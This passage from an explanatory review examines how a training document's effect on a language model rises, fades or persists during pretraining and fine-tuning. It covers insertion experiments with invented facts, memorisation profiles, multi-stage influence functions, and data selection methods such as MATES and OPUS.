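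| Step | Score with the documents | Score without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1,500 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,800 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Comparing the two runs at step 1,500 would suggest that the documents account for most of the skill, while comparing them at step 2,000 would show no effect. Both results are correct for their checkpoints, but neither alone shows that the documents made the skill appear 100 steps earlier.

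Extra data doesn't always make a model learn a skill sooner. When Lee and colleagues gave induction tokens more weight very early in training, induction heads formed later. In Chen and colleagues' two larger models, the duplicated sequences lowered the induction score before speeding up its rise.

### Inserting invented facts

Researchers can insert text about things that don't exist, so that no other document in the corpus can teach the same facts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this with OLMo, a family of open language models, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining from checkpoints saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, with the original optimizer state and data. They added 120 invented passages, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars.

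The model trained once on 40 of the passages, ten times on another 40 at intervals of 100 steps, and ten times on the last 40 in different wordings. Training then continued for 1,500 steps on ordinary data alone. At every step, the researchers measured the log probability of phrases that completed sentences about the passages. Some of these sentences came straight from the text, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several facts.

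The log probability jumped after each exposure, reached a peak within 50 steps and then fell. It took several steps to peak because the optimizer spreads each gradient over several updates. The fall was close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

share of the peak gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the seven-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, with identical repeats and sentences taken straight from the text, a was 0.25. The model therefore lost about a quarter of the peak gain with each tenfold increase in steps after the peak. On the fitted line, about 60% of the gain remains 100 steps after the peak, 35% after 1,000 steps and nothing after about 25,000. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the measurements, which covered only about 1,500 steps.

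The unrolled formula predicts a fast drop followed by a slow one when a document's effect is spread over directions of high and low curvature. But Chang, Park and colleagues compared each log probability with its value before the first exposure, not with a parallel run that never included the passages, so general changes in the model could have affected the curves.

The table shows the results for sentences taken straight from the text, all starting from the middle checkpoints:

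| Model and insertions | Value of a | Extrapolated point where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, identical repeats | 0.25 | 105 billion tokens |
| 7 billion, reworded repeats | 0.21 | 234 billion tokens |
| 1 billion, identical repeats | 0.24 | 40 billion tokens |
| 1 billion, reworded repeats | 0.26 | 13 billion tokens |
| 7 billion, identical repeats, batches one sixteenth the size | 0.31 | 2.8 billion tokens |

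Identical repeats gave the larger model a bigger gain than reworded repeats at first, but the difference was gone by step 2,000. Chang, Park and colleagues conclude that models forget duplicated text faster, which would help explain why removing duplicates from a corpus improves training. However, the smaller model forgot the reworded passages faster at the middle checkpoint, which doesn't support this conclusion.

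At the same learning rate, the larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one and, according to the extrapolation, retained the gain for longer. With the smaller batch size, the gain disappeared after about 11,000 training steps, compared with about 25,000 for the larger batch size. The difference in the table is larger, at 37 times, because it is measured in tokens and each small batch contains 16 times fewer of them.

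More pretraining did not help the model learn more from each exposure. The latest checkpoint did forget identical repeats more slowly (a = 0.20), but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate. The slower forgetting probably came from the low learning rate late in the run.

Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that a model will not learn a fact, however long it trains, unless the fact recurs before the gain from its last appearance is gone. This would explain why language models are poor at rare facts. However, the estimates of the maximum interval between appearances depend on extrapolation, and the researchers expect the interval to vary with the type of knowledge.

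### Following passages through a whole run

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found a way to measure forgetting over a much longer period without inserting anything. Their comparison is held-out text from a validation set, which the models never train on. For a group of sequences, they compute

effect = (gain on the group) − (gain on held-out text)

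Both gains are increases in average log-likelihood, from a checkpoint just before the model trains on the group to a later one. Suppose the log-likelihood rises from −5,100 to −5,040 for the group and from −5,120 to −5,080 for held-out text. The gains are 60 and 40, so training on the group accounts for 20. The calculation assumes that both kinds of text would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. The effect is measured on the training text itself, so it captures memorisation but not whether a document helps with other texts.

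Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, during their first pass over the deduplicated Pile. The immediate effect was larger early in the run and followed the learning rate. It then shrank, but levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models memorised more and kept more of it, while the smallest showed no lasting effect. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted those for the 12-billion-parameter model.

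By the end of the pass, at step 95,000, the most recent sequences had the strongest effects, and many earlier groups had no statistically significant effect left. Lesci and colleagues think the learning rate explains this. A high rate strengthens the effect of new text and overwrites old text faster, while a low rate does the reverse. Each group contained only about 100 sampled sequences, so some earlier groups may still have had small effects that the test couldn't detect. Biderman and colleagues had found no relation between a text's position in the run and its memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods.

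The plateau also gives reason to doubt that a gain eventually falls to zero, as it does on Chang, Park and colleagues' fitted line. But the comparison isn't exact, because the longest delays can only involve text from early in the run, and gains on whole sequences may fade differently from gains on the phrases that state a fact.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a more direct test with OLMo 2, a later version of OLMo. It compares a run that includes one copy of each inserted document with a control run that includes none. At the end of training, the effect of a copy barely depended on when the model had trained on it. Among copies placed in the first 90% of the run, each additional 1,000 steps before placement increased the final effect by only 0.00036 nats (the usual unit of loss) per token. This seems to suggest that the model forgot nothing over the following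 45 billion tokens.

Comparing the two runs at every saved checkpoint showed instead that most of each copy's effect disappeared after exposure. Both findings can be true if early copies have a larger effect at first and lose more of it. For example, an early copy might initially lower the loss by 0.10 and keep 20% of this effect, while a later one lowers it by 0.04 and keeps 50%, so both have an effect of 0.02 at the end. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* attributes this cancellation to the learning rate schedule and warns that a different schedule would produce a different pattern. A document's position in the run also determines which other data surrounds it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of the learning rate.

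Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, also varied the number of copies. They trained pairs of models at two sizes, one and eight billion parameters. In each pair, one model trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text plus inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly chose how many times each text would appear, from 0 to 256. For the same number of copies, models trained on 100 billion tokens memorized a text more strongly than models trained on 500 billion. In six further runs, they inserted the texts during different phases of training and found that models can forget text they don't train on again.

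Wei, Godbole and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive text early in training, as Lesci and colleagues do. The OLMo 2 results suggest that, under some learning rate schedules, the position of a single copy may make little difference unless it is near the very end.

Experiments like these take a lot of compute, especially when each needs its own training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces this by combining many insertion experiments, including tests of forgetting and verbatim memorisation, in one run. The run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and took 15 days on eight processors.

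### Do effects survive a change of training stage?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on different data, which could preserve or erase the effects of earlier documents. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, study the effect of an entire training stage by retraining models without it. In a simple example, they trained a classifier first on upright handwritten digits, then on digits rotated by 45 degrees, and finally on digits rotated by 90 degrees. For each kind of test image, the stage with the same rotation had the largest estimated effect, so the upright digits still mattered after two stages of rotated ones.

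The estimates come from a version of the unrolled formula that follows a whole update and accounts for momentum and weight decay. The table shows their correlations across test examples with the results of skipping each stage and retraining:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

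Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error. The bound grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps, so early stages should be the hardest to score. The results for photographs fit this expectation, but the results for X-rays don't. A high correlation shows that the formula predicts which test examples a stage affects most, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect later stages erased.

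In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of an unwanted association. In a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour is linked to gender, so a model trained to recognise blond hair may also learn to use gender. They divided training into ten parts and scored each by its effect on predictions of gender. Retraining without the two parts that had the strongest positive effects lowered the average log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and retraining without the part that had the strongest negative effect raised it by 0.086. In a similar test, the predictions of a language model trained to detect toxic comments also changed in the expected directions.

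These experiments confirm that a block of earlier training can still affect the final model. But skipping a block removes many updates at once, so the model trains on less data and for fewer steps. When Zhang and colleagues skipped a full stage, they also restarted the optimizer and the learning rate schedule for the next stage. The results therefore don't show whether the effect of a single pretraining document would survive.

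A multi-stage influence function estimates this for individual documents. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, assume that fine-tuning finds the lowest value of its own loss plus a penalty, (α/2) times the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. A small change in the pretrained parameters then moves the fine-tuned ones too, which gives

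score = g_t · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ g_d

H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians of the pretraining and fine-tuning losses. The document's gradient, g_d, is computed on the pretrained model, and the target's gradient is computed on the fine-tuned model. Up to sign, H_pt⁻¹ g_d is the direction in which extra weight on the document would have shifted the pretrained model. The factor to its left describes how much of this shift remains after fine-tuning.

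Along a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the share of the shift that remains is α/(h + α). (The published formula omits the constant α in the numerator, which doesn't change the ranking of documents.) With α = 0.0001, half of the shift remains where h is 0.0001, but only about 1% where h is 0.01. According to this formula, a pretraining document keeps its effect in directions that the fine-tuning data hardly constrains.

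Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so Bao and colleagues checked whether fine-tuned models stay close to their pretrained versions. In two pairs of models, the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weights. They then asked a fine-tuned model factual questions and used the scores to search for sentences that stated the answers. The multi-stage score found more of these sentences than the ordinary influence function when damping was low, though all methods were far from perfect.

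Finding a sentence that states a fact doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from it. In one example, a model wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article was relevant but can't have been a good source for that answer, because it traced a very similar cookie to Japan. Bao and colleagues did not retrain without the high-scoring documents, so their estimates of effects that carry over from one stage to the next remain untested.

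### Skills and facts compared

The gap between a run with some data and a run without it can close from either side:

| What the data teaches | Run with the data | Run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying with induction heads | Learns sooner, then levels off | Catches up |
| An invented fact | Learns the fact, then forgets much of it | Never learns it |

Data may have little effect at the end of training because other data filled the gap or because the model forgot it, and the final loss is needed to tell which happened. The OLMo 2 study needed its control run for the same reason. Both runs trained on identical data after each inserted copy, so the gap between them narrowed because the run with the copy forgot it, rather than because the control caught up.

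A document may therefore not have a lasting effect even if it is the only source of a fact. The lighthouse document kept its full effect because no later document changed the parameter that encoded the height. In a real language model, later documents on other subjects change many of the same parameters, so a fact may need to be repeated for the model to retain it.

The evidence for a contrast between skills and facts comes from very different experiments, though the contrast is plausible. The induction head study removed about a tenth of the sequences from a short window in models with up to 160 million parameters. The fact studies inserted single passages into models that were mostly much larger, and measured probabilities instead of attention. Removing a single XML file would presumably not delay induction heads measurably.

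The more important difference may be how much equivalent data remains. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues' model solved none of its arithmetic problems after they deleted every worked example, so other data doesn't always make up for the loss of examples that teach a skill. But deleting one of the thousands of documents that name the capital of France would probably change nothing. A better test would vary the number of later documents that teach the same thing, for both a skill and a fact, and track each run alongside a control. The *Hubble* models, trained on up to 256 copies of a text, come close to this test for facts, but exact copies are a poor substitute for the varied documents that teach a skill.

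## Should data selection change as the model learns?

Scoring documents again during training is worth the compute only if their helpfulness changes. If the documents that help at step 10,000 still help at step 40,000, a developer can score the corpus once and keep the best part. If they don't, selecting documents with the current model's scores should yield better data than using old scores. Comparing the two is therefore a practical test of whether helpfulness changes, provided the fresh and old scores differ only in age.

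### Refreshing the scores every 10,000 steps

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, came close to this test. They pretrained models with 410 million and one billion parameters on web text for 50,000 steps. The first 10,000 steps used random documents. After that, they repeated the following cycle every 10,000 steps:

1. Take a random sample of documents. For each one, train the current model for one step on that document alone, and record how much its loss falls on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage.
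2. Train the small language model BERT to predict this drop from the document's text.
3. Use BERT to score the whole corpus.
4. Draw a fifth of the corpus at random, favouring documents with high scores, and train on it until the next cycle.

The first step of the cycle measures current helpfulness directly, without a gradient formula. For the larger model, each document takes about 2.5 seconds on one processor, which is far too slow for measuring a whole corpus. The 160,000 measurements in a full run take about 14 hours on eight processors, compared with four days for the pretraining itself.

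For comparison, Yu, Das and Xiong trained fixed versions of BERT on measurements from a single checkpoint, at step 10,000 or 50,000 of a run on random data. The fixed versions' predictions always had a correlation below 0.5 with the measured drops, while the refreshed predictions reached about 0.7 by step 40,000. Models trained on data selected by the fixed versions had notably lower accuracy, especially early on.

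This is good evidence for refreshing, but the age of the scores may not explain the whole difference. The refreshed BERT kept learning from new measurements, so it had probably trained on more of them by step 40,000. The fixed scores also came from a different run, and scores can transfer poorly between runs. A stricter test would give both versions the same number of measurements from the same run.

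Compared with random selection, MATES raised average accuracy on nine tests from 44.5% to 45.8% for the smaller model and from 46.4% to 47.5% for the larger one. DsDm, an earlier method that computes influence on LAMBADA once, reached 44.9% and 46.7%. Selecting data with MATES took 22% of the smaller model's total compute and 12% of the larger model's. Even with selection included, the larger model needed 43% as much compute to match the accuracy of random selection.

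Yu, Das and Xiong also looked at which texts scored highest at each checkpoint. The table gives ranks among 80,000 random documents, where 0 is the best:

| Text | Rank near the top | Rank at another checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A story on a blog | 0 at step 10,000 | 6,376 at step 20,000 |
| Wikipedia article on American football | 1 at step 20,000 | 22,998 at step 30,000 |
| Text on teaching critical thinking at universities | 3 at step 30,000 | 452 at step 40,000 |
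| Web page on forklift training | 1 at step 40,000 | 5,954 at step 10,000 |

The paper describes a shift from narrative to factual, academic and finally specialised text, which resembles the shift from literature to science in Pythia models. However, it gives only one example per checkpoint, and each was chosen for its very high rank, so noise alone would make it rank lower at other checkpoints. Three of the four examples also stayed within the top 8%, so a developer keeping the top fifth of documents would have kept them at both checkpoints and lost only the football article at one of them.

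### Selecting at every step

Ten thousand steps is a long time to keep the same scores. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, instead choose data at every training step. OPUS reads a group of candidate sequences, for example 32, and trains on half of them. It picks them one at a time, using the score

score = η (g_t · u_d) − η² (u_d · U)

where u_d is the candidate's gradient after the optimizer has rescaled it, and U is the sum of these rescaled gradients for the candidates already picked. The first term is the one-step dot product, adapted to the optimizer. The second penalises repetition within the batch, like the curvature term in In-Run Data Shapley, but replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix to save computation.

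Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 0.8), the learning rate is 0.5, and the candidates A, B and C have rescaled gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At first, A and B score 0.5 and C scores 0.4. Once A is in the batch, B's score falls to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. C's score is still 0.4, so C becomes the better choice.

OPUS draws candidates at random, favoring higher scores, rather than always taking the highest, because the target's gradient comes from a small, noisy sample. Computing everything directly would make training more than 3.5 times slower. OPUS compresses the gradients and scores only 512 tokens of each sequence, which reduces the extra compute to 4.7%.

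OPUS selects training data using a target set of corpus documents that resemble the questions in the ten evaluation tests, so it favors documents suited to those tests. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues therefore also evaluated it on six other tests, where it averaged 40.1%, compared with 39.4% for the next best method and 38.1% for random selection.

The table compares OPUS with filters that score the corpus once and with GREATS, an earlier method that also selects at every step but assumes plain SGD. The results are for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after training on 30 billion tokens of web text. The last column leaves out the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), in which a model decides what a pronoun refers to.

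| Method | When it scores data | Average of ten tests | Average without WSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Never | 40.29 | 40.71 |
| GREATS | Every step | 39.23 | 39.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Once | 40.74 | 41.00 |
| QuRating | Once | 40.72 | 41.18 |
| OPUS | Every step | 41.75 | 41.05 |

Nearly four fifths of OPUS's gain over random selection comes from WSC, where accuracy rose from 36.5% to 48.1%. Each WSC question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the rise is hardly evidence of a new skill. QuRating, whose document scores stay fixed during training, did slightly better than OPUS on the other nine tests. OPUS's gain was more convincing for the smaller GPT-2 Large trained with AdamW, where the average score rose from 39.29 to 41.43 and nearly every test improved.

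GREATS did worse than random selection on this corpus even though it refreshes its scores, so fresh scores don't help if they are poor estimates. The other filters rate general qualities such as educational value, whereas OPUS estimates each document's effect on a target. They therefore differ from OPUS in what they measure as well as when they measure it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of refreshing. That would require a run that computes OPUS's scores once, at an early checkpoint, and uses them for the rest of training.

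### Selecting only at certain times

A developer can also save compute by selecting data during only part of the run. Wang and colleagues tried this after using data value embedding to find the three phases. They trained Pythia-410M on the Pile and, during the chosen periods, filled each batch with documents whose gradients were similar in direction to those of validation texts. They used random batches the rest of the time.

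Selecting data in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as selecting throughout, with less than a fifth of the compute. Selecting only in the initial period of high influence, which lasted less than 4% of the run, gave about half the full improvement. If this holds for other runs, MATES may miss a substantial improvement by using random data for its first 10,000 steps.

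The experiment supports the idea that careful selection matters more at some times than at others. It doesn't test whether the best documents change, because the method computed fresh scores whenever it selected. The case for selecting at the start and end of training would be stronger if the same amount of selection in the middle gave a smaller improvement. Without that evidence, the result could mean that selecting part of the time is enough, regardless of when.

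### How far ahead should a score look?

MATES and OPUS both estimate the benefit of a single update. Deng and colleagues treat the horizon as an adjustable setting, K:

K-step score = g_t · (gap K steps after the update)

The gap is the one in the unrolled formula, calculated for AdamW, and g_t is the target's gradient at the current checkpoint. The score covers one step when K = 0 and the rest of the run when K equals the number of remaining steps.

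A longer horizon can change which document looks best. Suppose document A would lower the loss by 0.10 now, but only 0.02 of that reduction would remain after ten steps, while document B would lower it by 0.06 and 0.05 would remain. A would rank higher on a one-step score, but B would rank higher on a ten-step score. The ten-step ranking is reliable if the estimates are accurate to within 0.005, but not if they can be wrong by 0.05. Attribution error grows with the horizon, so the best horizon K is a compromise between seeing more of a document's effect and estimating it accurately.

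Deng and colleagues tested this on two small digit classifiers and on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned on two sets of instructions. In the short-horizon approach, they scored candidates during training, with a K of 2, 5 or 10 depending on the task. In the other, they scored the data over a whole completed run, then trained a new model on the best examples. The short-horizon approach did as well or better in all four cases.

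Errors over long horizons can explain this, but so can the age of the scores, since the short-horizon scores came from the model in training and the whole-run scores came from an earlier model. The benefit could therefore come from refreshing the scores, shortening the horizon, or both. Deng and colleagues expect whole-run scores to remain competitive, or even do better, when training is short or the learning rate is low.

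A separate test varied only K, on one of the digit classifiers:

| Learning rate | Best K among 2, 5, 10 and 25 | Learning rate × K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 25 | 0.0025 |

At a lower learning rate, each step adds less error, so the score can cover more future steps before the error outweighs the extra information. But the best K only doubled or slightly more than doubled each time the learning rate fell to a tenth, so a developer can't assume that K times the learning rate stays constant. The best K at the lowest rate was the largest one tested, so the true optimum may be higher. The learning rate usually falls during pretraining, so the best K might grow over the run, but Deng and colleagues didn't test selection in pretraining.

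Scoring documents by their effect over the next few training steps can also miss those that prepare the model for later learning. For example, selecting for quick gains in arithmetic might have excluded the code that later helped Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues' model learn arithmetic faster. Yu, Das and Xiong acknowledge a related limitation of MATES, which scores each document separately even though many advanced abilities build up over many batches.

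The gains from MATES and OPUS show that selecting data with one-step scores can still produce a better model after 25 or 30 billion tokens of training. It is unknown whether a longer horizon would have produced a better final model. A developer comparing horizons should judge them by the finished models, because a method that favours quick gains will tend to look good partway through training.

### Does putting documents in order help?

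Curriculum learning keeps the same data but changes its order, traditionally from easy to hard. If models benefit from different texts at different times, a good order should beat a random one, but results have been mixed. The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. Many researchers in it have sorted texts by sentence length, vocabulary variety or source difficulty, and found no consistent benefit.

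In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) replaced these human ideas of difficulty with influence scores. They first trained a model for ten passes over ten million words in random order, saving a checkpoint after each pass. At each checkpoint, they scored every document by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the other documents, so typical documents score higher than unusual ones. They then trained new models, sorting the documents in each pass by that pass's scores.

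Ordering documents by influence beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and by up to 4.6 points for a small Llama model. But sorting from high to low influence worked about as well as sorting from low to high. If the model needed certain documents first, reversing the order should have made the results worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from putting similar documents in the same batch.

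Other results also suggest that changing preferences aren't the main reason for the gains:

- One curriculum added up each document's scores over all ten checkpoints and alternated between high-scoring and low-scoring groups, in the same order on every pass. It still beat random order clearly in three of six comparisons, by 4.2 to 10.2 points.
- Curricula that moved gradually from one end of the influence ranking to the other over the whole run, without returning to earlier documents, were the worst for Llama, at 3.1 to 5.0 points below random order.
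- The researchers expected speech addressed to children to become less influential in later passes, but the mixture of sources in most of the sorted curricula hardly changed.

The comparison with random order has a weakness too. On two of the three datasets, the Llama model trained in random order ended with a higher loss on held-out text than it had at the beginning, so some curricula may have looked good because this baseline was poor. The experiments also used models with about 100 million parameters and repeated a tiny dataset ten times, so they provide little evidence about a large run that sees most documents once.

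### Mathematics and code at the end of pretraining

Developers of large models often change the data near the end of pretraining, for example by adding more mathematics, code or carefully edited text. This stage is called annealing or mid-training. It could work because the model can learn more from harder material by then. But the same schedule could be best even if a document were equally helpful at every checkpoint, because the learning rate changes during training and the model forgets some of what it saw earlier.

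Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero. A mathematics document would lower the final loss by 0.10 if the model trained on it at the peak learning rate and forgot nothing. Its immediate benefit is proportional to the learning rate, and later training erases part of it:

| Position in the run | Learning rate, share of peak | Immediate benefit | Share that lasts | Final benefit |
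|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.050 | 20% | 0.010 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.020 | 70% | 0.014 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.001 | 100% | 0.001 |

In this example, the document is best placed late in training, but not at the very end. Its lasting effect depends on its position, but its helpfulness per unit of learning rate is the same throughout, so the model hasn't become more ready for mathematics.

Real runs show a similar pattern. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measures the finished model's loss on each training batch, in the order the model saw them. When the learning rate falls to zero, the loss is lowest on batches from slightly before the final phase, so saving the best data for the very end may be a mistake. When the learning rate stays constant or falls only to a tenth of its peak, the loss is lowest on the last batches.

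*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) uses this curve to decide where to place data in a run. In its main test, the same high-quality data was placed in a different tenth of the run each time, and the best position was where the curve was lowest. When the learning rate drops in sudden steps, the lowest point can be well before the end of training.

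The shape of the curve depends mainly on how quickly AdamW's weight decay shrinks old updates. At each step, weight decay multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9999, so about 37% of an update remains after 10,000 steps. Runs with different learning rates, decay strengths or batch sizes had the same curve when their decay timescales matched. The timescale would be unlikely to predict the best position so well if that position depended on the model's readiness for harder text.

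The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes another experiment that is hard to explain by readiness alone, in which the share of curated data rose in the last 10% of training under two learning rate schedules. The cosine schedule lowered the learning rate gradually through the run and was nearly flat at the end. The warmup-stable-decay schedule kept the rate high until the last 10% and then lowered it quickly. The extra curated data gave the best result with warmup-stable-decay (a score of 38.10) but slightly hurt performance with cosine. Without curated data, the two schedules had reached nearly the same final loss.

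Both the cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. If the final decay was linear and the cosine covered the whole run, the learning rates over the last 10% of the run added up to about five times as much under warmup-stable-decay as under cosine. The report suggests that the learning rate under cosine was too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture. This supports the advice in the title of *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026).

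The late use of mathematics and code is therefore weak evidence that a document's helpfulness changes during training. Developers presumably also have practical reasons for the schedule, such as a limited supply of good documents or the chance to try several final mixtures from one checkpoint. Specialised text may still become more useful once a model has learned the basics, as the MATES examples suggest.

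Researchers could separate the explanations by inserting the same mathematical text at several points in a run with a constant learning rate and measuring the gain after the same number of further steps. Chang, Park and colleagues did something similar with invented facts, and later checkpoints did not learn more from each exposure than earlier ones. The result could differ for mathematics, which builds on earlier knowledge more than an isolated fact does.
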